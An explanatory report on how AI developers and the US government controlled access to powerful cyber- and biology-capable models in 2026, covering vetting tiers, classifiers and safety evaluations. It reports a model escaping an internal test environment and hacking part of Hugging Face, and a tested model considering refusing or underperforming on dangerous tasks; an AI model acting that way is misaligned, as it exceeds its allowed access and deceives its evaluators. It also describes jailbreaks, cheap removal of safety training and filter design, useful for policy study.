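# Who may use powerful AI tools: trust in the user, safety checks or government review

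## What it means to control access to an AI tool

Access control for AI models means limiting who may use a model, how much of its ability each user gets, and on what conditions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a precedent from 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because its staff worried about disinformation. In 2026 the worry became more concrete, because the strongest models can now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and can do some of the biology needed to design a dangerous virus. Their developers, and then the White House, began to choose who could use them.

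An access rule sets who may use a model, at what level of capability and on what conditions. The gatekeeper, who applies the rule, may be the developer, a government office or an independent body. People disagree about what access should depend on. Some would vet the person requesting it, some would test the model and its protections, and some would leave the decision to officials. Others would keep access open unless there is a strong reason to restrict it. The first three approaches assume that someone can refuse access, which depends on where the model runs.

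### Hosted models and open weights

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. A developer can keep that file on servers it controls and let customers send requests to the model through a website or an API (a channel by which one program sends requests to another). Or it can publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model *open-weight*. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's strongest GPT models are available only in the first way.

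The developer of a hosted model can control access at several points, starting with the account. Individuals who want OpenAI's security features have to verify their identity and protect the account with hardware keys, small devices that confirm a login. The account is then given a tier. In Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, the Blue tier covers everyday defensive work such as analysing malware, and the Red tier covers advanced security testing that a system's owner has authorised. After approval, an administrator still has to enable the tier for particular staff or projects. The most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval and accepts API requests only from internet addresses on a list.

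Anthropic also controls access with filters called *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse in an exchange. When the company launched its Fable 5 model in June, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered any request that the classifiers flagged as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and the user got a notice. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A second product, Mythos 5, went only to vetted organisations. It was the same model as Fable 5, with some of the filters turned off by a setting on Anthropic's servers.

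Anthropic also keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days so that its staff can catch attacks spread across many requests. Business customers dislike this. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that in September the company announced safeguards that it considers as protective as keeping no data, while still letting it police misuse.

A developer that hosts its model can also turn it off, but it can exclude particular groups of users only by what it knows about them. After a US order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic cut off access for every customer on 12 June. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this included Americans because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

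Once a model's weights are published, the host's controls no longer apply to downloaded copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that these lost controls include monitoring, rate limits, revoking access, updating the safeguards and discontinuing the model. Anyone with the file can retrain it, merge it with other models, connect it to tools and pass it on, and the developer may never know. Training the model to refuse harmful requests before release helps little, because further training can undo it. In one older experiment that Toh and Jain review, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Tests on the published model therefore reveal little about the versions people end up running. A similar attack can work on a hosted model if the owner lets customers fine-tune it, but the owner can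 notice and revoke the customer's access.

The developer of an open-weight model has control only before release, when it decides which abilities to train in and whether to publish the model at all. Toh and Jain accept that open weights have benefits such as privacy, local adaptation and independent auditing, and they would keep weights open for less capable systems.

Hosting a model also does not fully prevent others from gaining its capabilities. Competitors can *distil* it by collecting its answers in bulk and training their own model on them, and the copy may have no safeguards. They can also catch up independently. After the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, judged that open models may trail the leading closed ones by quarters rather than years.

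### Why the dangerous skill is also the useful one

Gatekeepers' job is harder because they mostly can't remove a tool's harmful abilities and leave the rest. These abilities are *dual-use*, meaning the same skill can be used to protect or to harm.

Finding software flaws is the clearest case of work that can serve both defenders and attackers. All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider crash the program or take it over. To find one, someone reads the code, guesses an input that its author did not foresee, and tries it. To show that the flaw is real, they write an *exploit*, a piece of code that triggers it. Defenders and attackers do the same work up to this point, but a defender then reports the flaw to the program's maintainers, while an attacker uses it.

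Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a scheme giving selected defenders early access to the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes three examples of what the model found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. The maintainers have since patched all of these flaws, but someone with access to the model and other intentions could have run the same searches without reporting the results.

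*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a demonstration in which OpenAI staff asked for a working exploit for a known flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. With an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 refused and offered alternatives such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With an account in Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's vetting scheme, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. It still refused to attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of users, carried out that attack and broke into a test machine. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less and had not tried to make it much more capable.

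Both accounts sent the same exploit request, so no one could tell from the wording whether it was safe to answer. A filter that checks only text can't determine who owns the server, so it will let some attackers through or turn some defenders away, and usually both. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to turn more defenders away by setting its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

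Defending with an AI tool takes longer than attacking with one. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that models now find so many flaws that the slow part of security work is checking, disclosing and patching them. Defenders who have the tool must still do all of that, while an attacker who has it needs only one flaw that nobody has patched yet.

The same is true in biology. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The Mythos models did this better than sophisticated specialised software, without any training aimed at the task. People developing gene therapies need this skill, and so would someone making a biological weapon.

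### What the gatekeeper checks, and who does the checking

Arguments about access often confuse who decides with how they decide. "The government should decide" answers only the first question. Officials could check each applicant, test the model's filters, or simply grant approval, and these are very different rules.

A rule on access to an AI tool can depend on the user's identity, purpose and security, on the model and its safeguards, or on an official's approval. Approval is an odd criterion because it is a fact about the official's decision, not about the user or the model. An approved user gets access whether the official examined both carefully or neither.

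The checker can also apply a criterion that someone else sets. In June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Most of the possible combinations of checker and criterion had an example by the end of 2026.

| Criterion | Developer checks | Government checks | Independent body checks |
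|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient | OpenAI reviews applicants to Daybreak | The order of 12 June barred users by nationality | Possible: one vetting office serving several developers |
| The model with its safeguards | Anthropic attacks its own filters before release | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's filters | Outside testers, working with Anthropic, tried to break the same filters |
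| An official's approval | OpenAI admitted only approved customers to GPT-5.6 Sol | Officials decide which customers to approve | Possible: an auditor confirms that every user is on the official list |

In Toh and Jain's comparison, developers who grade their own models are fast, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators have authority, but they are slow and their thresholds are coarse. Toh and Jain would give the job to independent evaluators, who would publish their criteria. Publication matters separately from who does the testing, because two governments can both test models but differ in whether outsiders can read the rules. RUSI contrasts the European Union's AI Office with the American arrangement under Executive Order 14409. The AI Office may examine models under powers written into a public statute, while American officials measure a model's hacking ability against a classified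 threshold, as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Some cases are hard to classify. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models, but a White House official told the broadcaster that the administration gives no approvals for private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

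### Two senses of trust

The "trust" in "trusted access" is the gatekeeper's trust in a recipient. It covers such things as whether an applicant is who she claims to be, whether she will do what she wrote on the form, and whether she can keep her password from being stolen. Documents, references and usage logs can help the gatekeeper judge these things.

A clean record among vetted users does little to earn the public's trust in the gatekeeper. That trust depends on whether the gatekeeper applies its rule evenly, whether it gains from the outcome, and whether rejected applicants can appeal. Axios argued in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that access to models has become a competitive advantage among security firms. A developer that chooses among applicants therefore also helps decide which firms succeed. Government gatekeepers have a similar problem. According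 to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the companies that had read the White House's unpublished review framework by September were the big ones, and most open-source developers had not seen it.

A gatekeeper could keep out every criminal and still favour its own customers. A public body with an excellent reputation could be easy to fool. Efforts to improve vetting may reduce public trust, because they give the gatekeeper more identity documents and logs.

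### Three invented applicants

Who gets access depends heavily on the criterion used, as three hypothetical applicants show. The first is a rural hospital's two-person security team, which wants to find flaws in the ageing software behind its scanners and patient records. The second is a security researcher who lives outside the United States, has no employer, and reports flaws in free software as a sideline. The third works for a contractor that has already passed a developer's vetting, and he plans to sell whatever flaws the tool finds.

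Recipient vetting should admit the hospital, if two people can manage the paperwork and the security requirements. The researcher would get only some of the access, because individuals can apply for OpenAI's Blue tier but not for Red, and with Blue alone the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards. The dishonest employee already has access, because the developer vetted his firm and the firm's administrator gave him the tool. Only the logs offer a chance of catching him.

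A rule based only on the model and its safeguards gives all three the same filtered version. The filters block some honest requests from the hospital and the researcher. The employee can't use his employer's good name to avoid the filters, but he could still get around them with a *jailbreak*, a way of getting the model past its safeguards.

If the rule requires an official's approval, access depends largely on officials' priorities. They might count the hospital as infrastructure, though they could easily overlook a small rural one. The researcher would have lost access in June because of nationality alone, and is unlikely to be on a list of companies. The employee would again get access through his firm.

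Controlling access would be pointless if an open-weight model were equally capable, since anyone could download it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how Anthropic began in August to put Mythos 5 into security products that teams like the hospital's already use, so the hospital's team might also get the model's findings without applying for access.

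### April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and gives Mythos Preview to selected companies.
- 7 May: OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary government review of the strongest models.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners.
- 12 June: Anthropic suspends both models for all customers, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records.
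- 26 June: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, and officials let Mythos 5 return for a small group.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns worldwide, a day after the government lifts its export controls.
- 17 July: CNBC's report that the White House is choosing who gets new models appears.
- August: The White House completes its review framework but does not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
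- 1 September: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 stays with vetted partners.
- 25 September: News breaks of a White House request that developers hold models back from British testers, in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).
- 6 October: Anthropic opens three access tiers to which security teams can apply.
- 13 October: The framework is still unpublished, writes Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.
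- 9 November: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to the public and, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets out, Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations only.
- Into December: OpenAI's Daybreak Red tier remains closed to individual applicants.

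## Trust in the recipient: developers vet their users

The wording of a request does not show whether a defender or an attacker sent it, so people who favour vetting want developers to consider who is asking, which systems they look after, and how they have recently used the tool. OpenAI reasoned this way in February, when it launched its vetting scheme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

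Vetting lets a developer apply strict safeguards to the public and much looser ones to vetted users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, with the public's safeguards, completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to vetted customers, completed 95%. No developer could responsibly give everyone the looser safeguards, so without vetting, professionals who do this work legally would also be limited to the public version.

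The case for vetting users also depends on timing. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, attackers will get these abilities whatever Anthropic does, and a developer can help most by giving defenders access first.

A vetted user also has more to lose than an anonymous one, who can replace a lost account by opening another. The developer knows who the vetted user is and can respond to suspicious behaviour in stages. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, lists smaller quotas, a new identity check, a move to a lower tier and finally removal.

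All of this assumes that a developer can tell trustworthy applicants from the rest, which is a question of evidence for a later section.

### From structured access to a head start

Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, named this idea in *Structured Access* (2022), before the models it now governs existed. Developers at the time tended to think of two options, publishing a model or keeping it private. Shevlane described a third, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and people use it remotely. The developer then needs to limit what people may do with the system and stop them from modifying or copying it.

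A developer that controls access to its model can set different limits for different users. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposed a cybersecurity policy based on this idea, called *differential access*. The policy would promote access to low-risk tools, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Defenders would have priority under all three approaches, including denial by default.

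The purpose of vetting users changed between the two works. Shevlane mainly wanted to contain dangerous abilities, and a developer with that aim loses little by turning away a doubtful applicant. If the aim is to help defenders get ahead, the developer fails by admitting too few of them. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 was about whether it is worse to admit a dangerous user or to turn away a defender.

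### Project Glasswing: a list of partners

Anthropic chose the first recipients itself. In April it named eleven outside partners for Project Glasswing: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them. Open-source maintainers could request access through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

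Partners used Mythos Preview to search their own code and the open-source code they rely on, to examine compiled programs from the outside, and to attempt authorised break-ins. Anthropic paid for early use with up to $100 million in credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million that it produced. The partners agreed to share what they learned with each other where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

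On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. This time it said it chose organisations by how much harm a successful attack on their code would do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, though the company did not specify these in its announcement.

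Anthropic also did not name the new partners. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* identified two from its own sources, the cloud-security firm Netskope and the data-management firm Rubrik. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also had access. Outsiders knew the rule but mostly could not check how Anthropic had applied it.

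Glasswing now had about 200 members. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, Glasswing included at most one in a thousand of them.

### Trusted Access for Cyber: enrolment and tiers

In February, OpenAI began letting individuals verify their identity to get fewer refusals on security work. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that the check was a photo of a government ID, processed by the identity company Persona. Anyone who wanted a still more permissive model in February had to ask to join an invite-only programme.

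In April OpenAI set out to expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, as its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes. Approved applicants first got the existing models with looser safeguards. Those willing to do more to prove that they were professional defenders could then ask for higher tiers. The highest included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to take apart compiled software without its source code, a standard way of studying malware. OpenAI first released it to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

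Users face stricter requirements at higher tiers. From 1 June OpenAI required individuals who used its most permissive models to protect their accounts with logins that resist phishing, the theft of passwords through fake messages and websites. An organisation could instead attest that its own login system had this protection. The requirement matters because a thief who takes over a vetted account gains the access its owner was trusted with.

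OpenAI also warned that it might limit uses it cannot see. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer stores none of their prompts or answers. Others reach the models through another company's platform, so OpenAI may not know who the user is or what the work is for. Vetting happens before access, and anything that changes afterwards, including the user's intentions, will show up only in the logs, so a developer that gives up the logs has to rely entirely on the initial vetting.

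In November OpenAI added more conditions for its strongest security model. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported extra identity and account requirements, more monitoring, and more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI when a user asks for something high-risk. OpenAI added these conditions partly because its own models had escaped an internal test environment earlier in the year and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI code. OpenAI was the user in that case, so no identity check would have helped. It responded by training GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the incident to make it respect instructions about which systems it may touch.

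The view that risk depends on who uses a tool and how they use it holds only if the tool does just what the user wants. If a model exceeds its limits, a hospital with a spotless record could still end up attacking a neighbouring organisation, so someone would need to test the model even if user vetting were perfect.

### Who gets to defend themselves

OpenAI presented its April expansion as a matter of principle, writing that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The action plan from the same month did not mention Anthropic, but it rejected limiting such systems to "a very small number of approved partners", because attackers would not wait and criminal groups would adopt whatever tools they could find.

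The practical half of this argument is strong, because staff who read applications one by one can't handle hundreds of thousands of them. Anthropic's own estimate of the need is better evidence for this than OpenAI's rhetoric. OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria that software could increasingly apply.

The other half is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI still has to write the criteria and decide what the software accepts as proof. With automation, OpenAI sets a rule instead of judging each case, but the decision is just as central. A published rule is still worth having, since it lets applicants see in advance what they need and leaves less room for favours.

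Anthropic defended its short list on 2 June by writing that a general release would need highly robust protections against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. OpenAI had said in April that its existing safeguards were good enough for broad release of its current models. The two statements concerned different models. Anthropic was limiting access to a new model with abilities the public had never had, while OpenAI was mostly limiting access to a less restricted version of a model already on sale, so it risked less by letting more people in.

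Later events support this reading. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the release of a later model, Astra, after it reached what the company considers critical hacking ability in August. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public behind classifiers only a week after saying that nobody had adequate safeguards. Each company became stricter or looser as its models and filters changed, and neither acted as if it had a fixed view of who deserves access.

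OpenAI's lower tiers also gave users less access than the language of democratisation suggests. In April Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as moving away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who uses them. By August OpenAI had divided the scheme, now part of its Daybreak programme, into the Blue and Red tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2% of the advanced requests in the test described above, against 1.5% for the public version. OpenAI had removed the outer filters for Blue users, but the model's own training still made it refuse. Blue was useful for everyday work such as investigating incidents, which the test did not cover. Applicants needed Red for the advanced work, and the trade publication The Stack described Red's new model as reserved for "the inner circle".

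### The rules at the end of 2026

On 6 October Anthropic opened applications for a new version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. The program has three tiers, and Glasswing's members are moving into the highest. The two companies' schemes now look broadly similar, but they differ in what they let ordinary applicants use.

| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
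| Everyday defensive work | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals | Blue, for organisations and individuals |
| Newest model at that level | Mythos 5.2, with reduced cyber safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, with standard safeguards |
| Authorised attacks and exploit writing | Red Team Access, for organisations, up to 75 users | Red, for approved businesses |
| Most restricted level | Specialized Access, up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval |
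| What applicants know in advance | Documents and security controls for each tier | General factors that OpenAI weighs |
| Records of use | Anthropic keeps data unless it grants an exemption | Approval does not include zero data retention |

The second row shows that the two companies have swapped positions since April. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 refers to vetted organisations, but the programme's rules also allow independent researchers to apply. They need a paid account, a government photo ID, a description of their work and possibly a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but by late November it no longer accepted individual applications for Red and said only that some individuals might have access as an exception.

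Defense Access covers only part of what Mythos 5.2 can do, including responding to incidents, analysing malware and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Writing exploits and breaking into systems with the owner's permission require Red Team Access, for which Anthropic asks much more of applicants. An in-house team has to show that its employer runs a serious security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a scheme, at least a year old, that pays outsiders who find bugs. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide some evidence of skill, such as professional certificates, published research or an edited test report.

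A security-testing firm can qualify more simply, for example with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Smaller firms without such a credential need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, at least two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic says that fitting one of these descriptions doesn't guarantee approval.

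The applicant's employer must also sign an attestation that it has certain controls, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. The attestation gives Anthropic grounds to remove a firm that lied, but it is a weaker check than an inspection.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application in depth together with the US government, so at this level the developer's vetting and the government's review are partly the same procedure. Anthropic sets no target date for these reviews. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, because Anthropic considers Defense Access sufficient for most operators.

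Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Those who request a high tier but qualify only for a lower one get the lower tier while the review continues. Red Team reviews are meant to take two weeks, but high demand has made them slower. A late decision may harm a firm as much as a refusal if it has already signed a contract to test a client's systems.

OpenAI publishes less about how it decides. It weighs identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Applicants can guess what helps but can't tell how much is enough. Anthropic's list of documents comes closer to the objective criteria OpenAI called for in April.

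The rural hospital imagined earlier could realistically qualify for the entry tiers, though with some effort. Anthropic requires users to log in with a second factor and to replace API keys, the long passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December it will require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting long-lived keys. A two-person team can manage this but would struggle to produce the documents for Red Team Access. Anthropic advises organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

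### Biology

Anthropic runs a separate scheme for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program. The consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) described it in September as invite-only, but by November Anthropic was telling life scientists they could apply for advanced capabilities through it. Approval in one field does not carry over to the other, so a security team with the highest cyber tier is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

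Fable 5.1 sent flagged biology questions from researchers without approval to an older model, so a scientist who ran the same analysis on a hundred genes could get some results from one model and some from the other. IntuitionLabs recommended recording the exact model used and every such switch, and repeating any important analysis.

The argument for vetting is somewhat different in biology. A software defender with early access to a model can find a flaw and patch it before others learn of it. A biologist with early access may help develop a vaccine or a treatment, but that takes far longer and doesn't remove a vulnerability the way a patch does. The main benefit of vetting in biology is therefore that gene therapy and drug research can continue while the public version of the model stays strict. Admitting the wrong user is also more worrying in biology, because defenders have no quick fix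 for what that user might do.

### Choosing winners

The early partner lists fit the complaint that developers choose winners among security firms. In April, Anthropic's list included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, but not most of their competitors. It also included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Partners would become paying customers once their credits ran out.

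OpenAI's enrolment was easier, but its most prominent participants were fairly similar to Glasswing's. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up by mid-April. Eight were banks or investment firms, most of the others were technology or security companies, and five had also been Glasswing launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks.

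Both developers say they choose companies by how many people depend on their software. A flaw in a widely used operating system or firewall exposes everyone who relies on it, so a company that fixes its own code protects millions of people who never applied for access. This is a good reason, and a gatekeeper with no commercial interest would probably choose many of the same companies. But outsiders cannot tell from the list whether the motive was protection or profit, because the companies with the most users also tend to be the biggest customers. They could judge better if they knew who was chosen, why, and which applications were rejected, but Anthropic has not published even the names of most Glasswing participants.

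The developers also point to the money they have set aside for defenders with smaller budgets. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software in August. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to a grant programme and then, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for essential services. Prices have also fallen. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million produced, about a third of what Anthropic set for Mythos Preview. These measures help defenders who can't afford access, but not those the developer turns down. OpenAI says only that a purchase alone does not guarantee access, so a large contract could still count in an applicant's favour.

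Developers serve small organisations mainly through other companies. In its April plan, OpenAI acknowledged that many smaller hospitals, schools and water utilities could not operate such models themselves, and promised to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, KPMG, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among the partners. A partner uses the model on the customer's systems, but the customer never gets access to the model. Anthropic has a similar rule for firms that do security work for clients. The client receives finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed, and cannot prompt the model.

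This probably protects more hospitals than any application form could. It is also safer because the developer has to watch a few dozen firms rather than thousands of small, poorly defended organizations. But it strengthens the complaint about winners, because hospitals that want the model's help now have to buy it from a company the developer approved. Rival security firms without approval have to compete using a weaker tool.

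Security firms also worry that the developers vetting them are their competitors. Anthropic sells Claude Security, and OpenAI sells Daybreak's scanning and patching tools. In late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from their sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had set their accounts not to share it. Johnson reported that users reacted angrily, fearing that they would be training a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then said that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The users had little bargaining power, because OpenAI needs their logs for vetting and might learn their methods from those logs.

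When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might, in the medium term, be the best place for large cybersecurity projects of this kind. As of December, each developer still decides whom to admit to its ordinary tiers.

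## Safety checks: release a model when its safeguards hold

Most people who use AI will never apply to a verification programme, and most of what they want from a strong model has nothing to do with breaking into computers or designing viruses. A safety check suits them better than vetting because the developer tests the model instead of the user. Once the remaining risk is acceptable, everyone can use the model without proving their identity.

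The argument has three premises. The first is that testers can measure how much harm the model could help someone do without safeguards. The second is that they can measure how much of that help a determined attacker could still get with the safeguards on. The third is that someone can set an acceptable level of remaining risk, preferably before seeing the results. Each premise is partly true. Measurement works fairly well for hacking and badly for biology, testers can expose weak safeguards but can't prove that strong ones will hold, and the developer still sets the acceptable level mostly by judgement.

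Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are a good case to examine because they are the same model, so any difference in what they will do for a user comes from the safeguards. The pairing has lasted through three versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still gives the safeguards as Anthropic's reason for letting all users have Fable. The safety check determines only what the public gets, and people who want the rest still have to apply.

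### From evaluation to release

Before launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic's staff measured what the model could do with its safeguards off, because an attacker who defeated them would gain those abilities. They then compared the results with thresholds in the company's safety framework, a published policy on which abilities call for extra protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the two models, describes two levels for biological and chemical weapons and two for hacking.

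| Field | Lower level | Higher level | Judgement on Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a known kind of weapon | CB-2: stands in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind | Treated as CB-1, judged to be below CB-2 |
| Cyberattacks | Tier 1: gives meaningful help with known methods, but large operations still need people | Tier 2: runs whole operations by itself and develops new methods | Tier 1 |

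Mythos 5 reached neither of the higher levels. The results still worried Anthropic's staff, so the company gave Fable 5 new filters covering most of biology and chemistry and a wide range of hacking. The restrictions that users noticed most therefore came from the company's judgement rather than its thresholds.

The hacking filters work in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. When it flags something, a separate AI model examines the conversation, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. Anthropic gave extra weight in training these filters to long tasks that the model carries out by itself, because those make widespread abuse possible. In one hacking test, the filters caught 407 of 410 attempts, though on average only after 27 turns.

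Staff and outside testers then tried to break the filters, and Anthropic released Fable 5 while some testers were still trying. Since then it has monitored use, taken reports of jailbreaks from outside researchers and retrained the filters when necessary. Almost immediately after the release, a jailbreak report led the US government to restrict both models, and Anthropic had to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases.

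### Hacking is easier to measure than biology

A computer can grade a hacking test without human interpretation. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model receives a set of crashes in an old version of Firefox and has to turn one of them into an exploit that copies a secret file, so the computer only has to check whether the model copied it. Mythos 5, without safeguards, succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers when Fable 5's filters trigger, succeeded in 8.8%.

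It's less clear how well such scores predict attacks on real targets. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos 5 against a simulated company network, and the model took it over completely in 6 of 10 attempts. No model the institute had tried, including Mythos 5, completed the attack on a similar network with basic protections such as antivirus software. None of these simulations included people responding to the attack. The institute concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly protected networks once it was already inside, and it drew no strong conclusion about industrial control systems.

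The equivalent test in biology would require making a weapon. Anthropic could not even test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so it relied on experts' opinions of written plans and on narrower computer tasks.

The strongest evidence of danger came from an exercise about protecting crops. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs scored higher than all three specialist pairs. Graders estimated that plans of this kind would take 40 to 95 working days without AI.

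That looks a lot like CB-2, where a model substitutes for rare expertise. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 below the threshold because in other exercises it rarely produced new ideas, went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them, and gave overly optimistic timelines. When five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, every plan had critical gaps. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. With only six pairs in the crop exercise, one or two unusually good biologists could also have changed the ranking.

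Written plans may overstate what people can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Anthropic's trial on chemical weapons found that the model helped, but it compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and graders scored what they wrote.

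Hong and colleagues' trial is much better evidence about novices, because it had more people and measured what they did. It is weak evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams. Its result was not statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a modest effect. The models were already old when the paper came out in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Trials like this take months to run and publish, while Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November. They can correct a developer's assumptions, but they will rarely be ready in time for a release decision.

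The model being tested can also distort the results. For some biology tests, Anthropic used a version trained without the usual refusals, but even this version considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of the dangerous tasks. Anthropic concluded that this had not changed the overall result.

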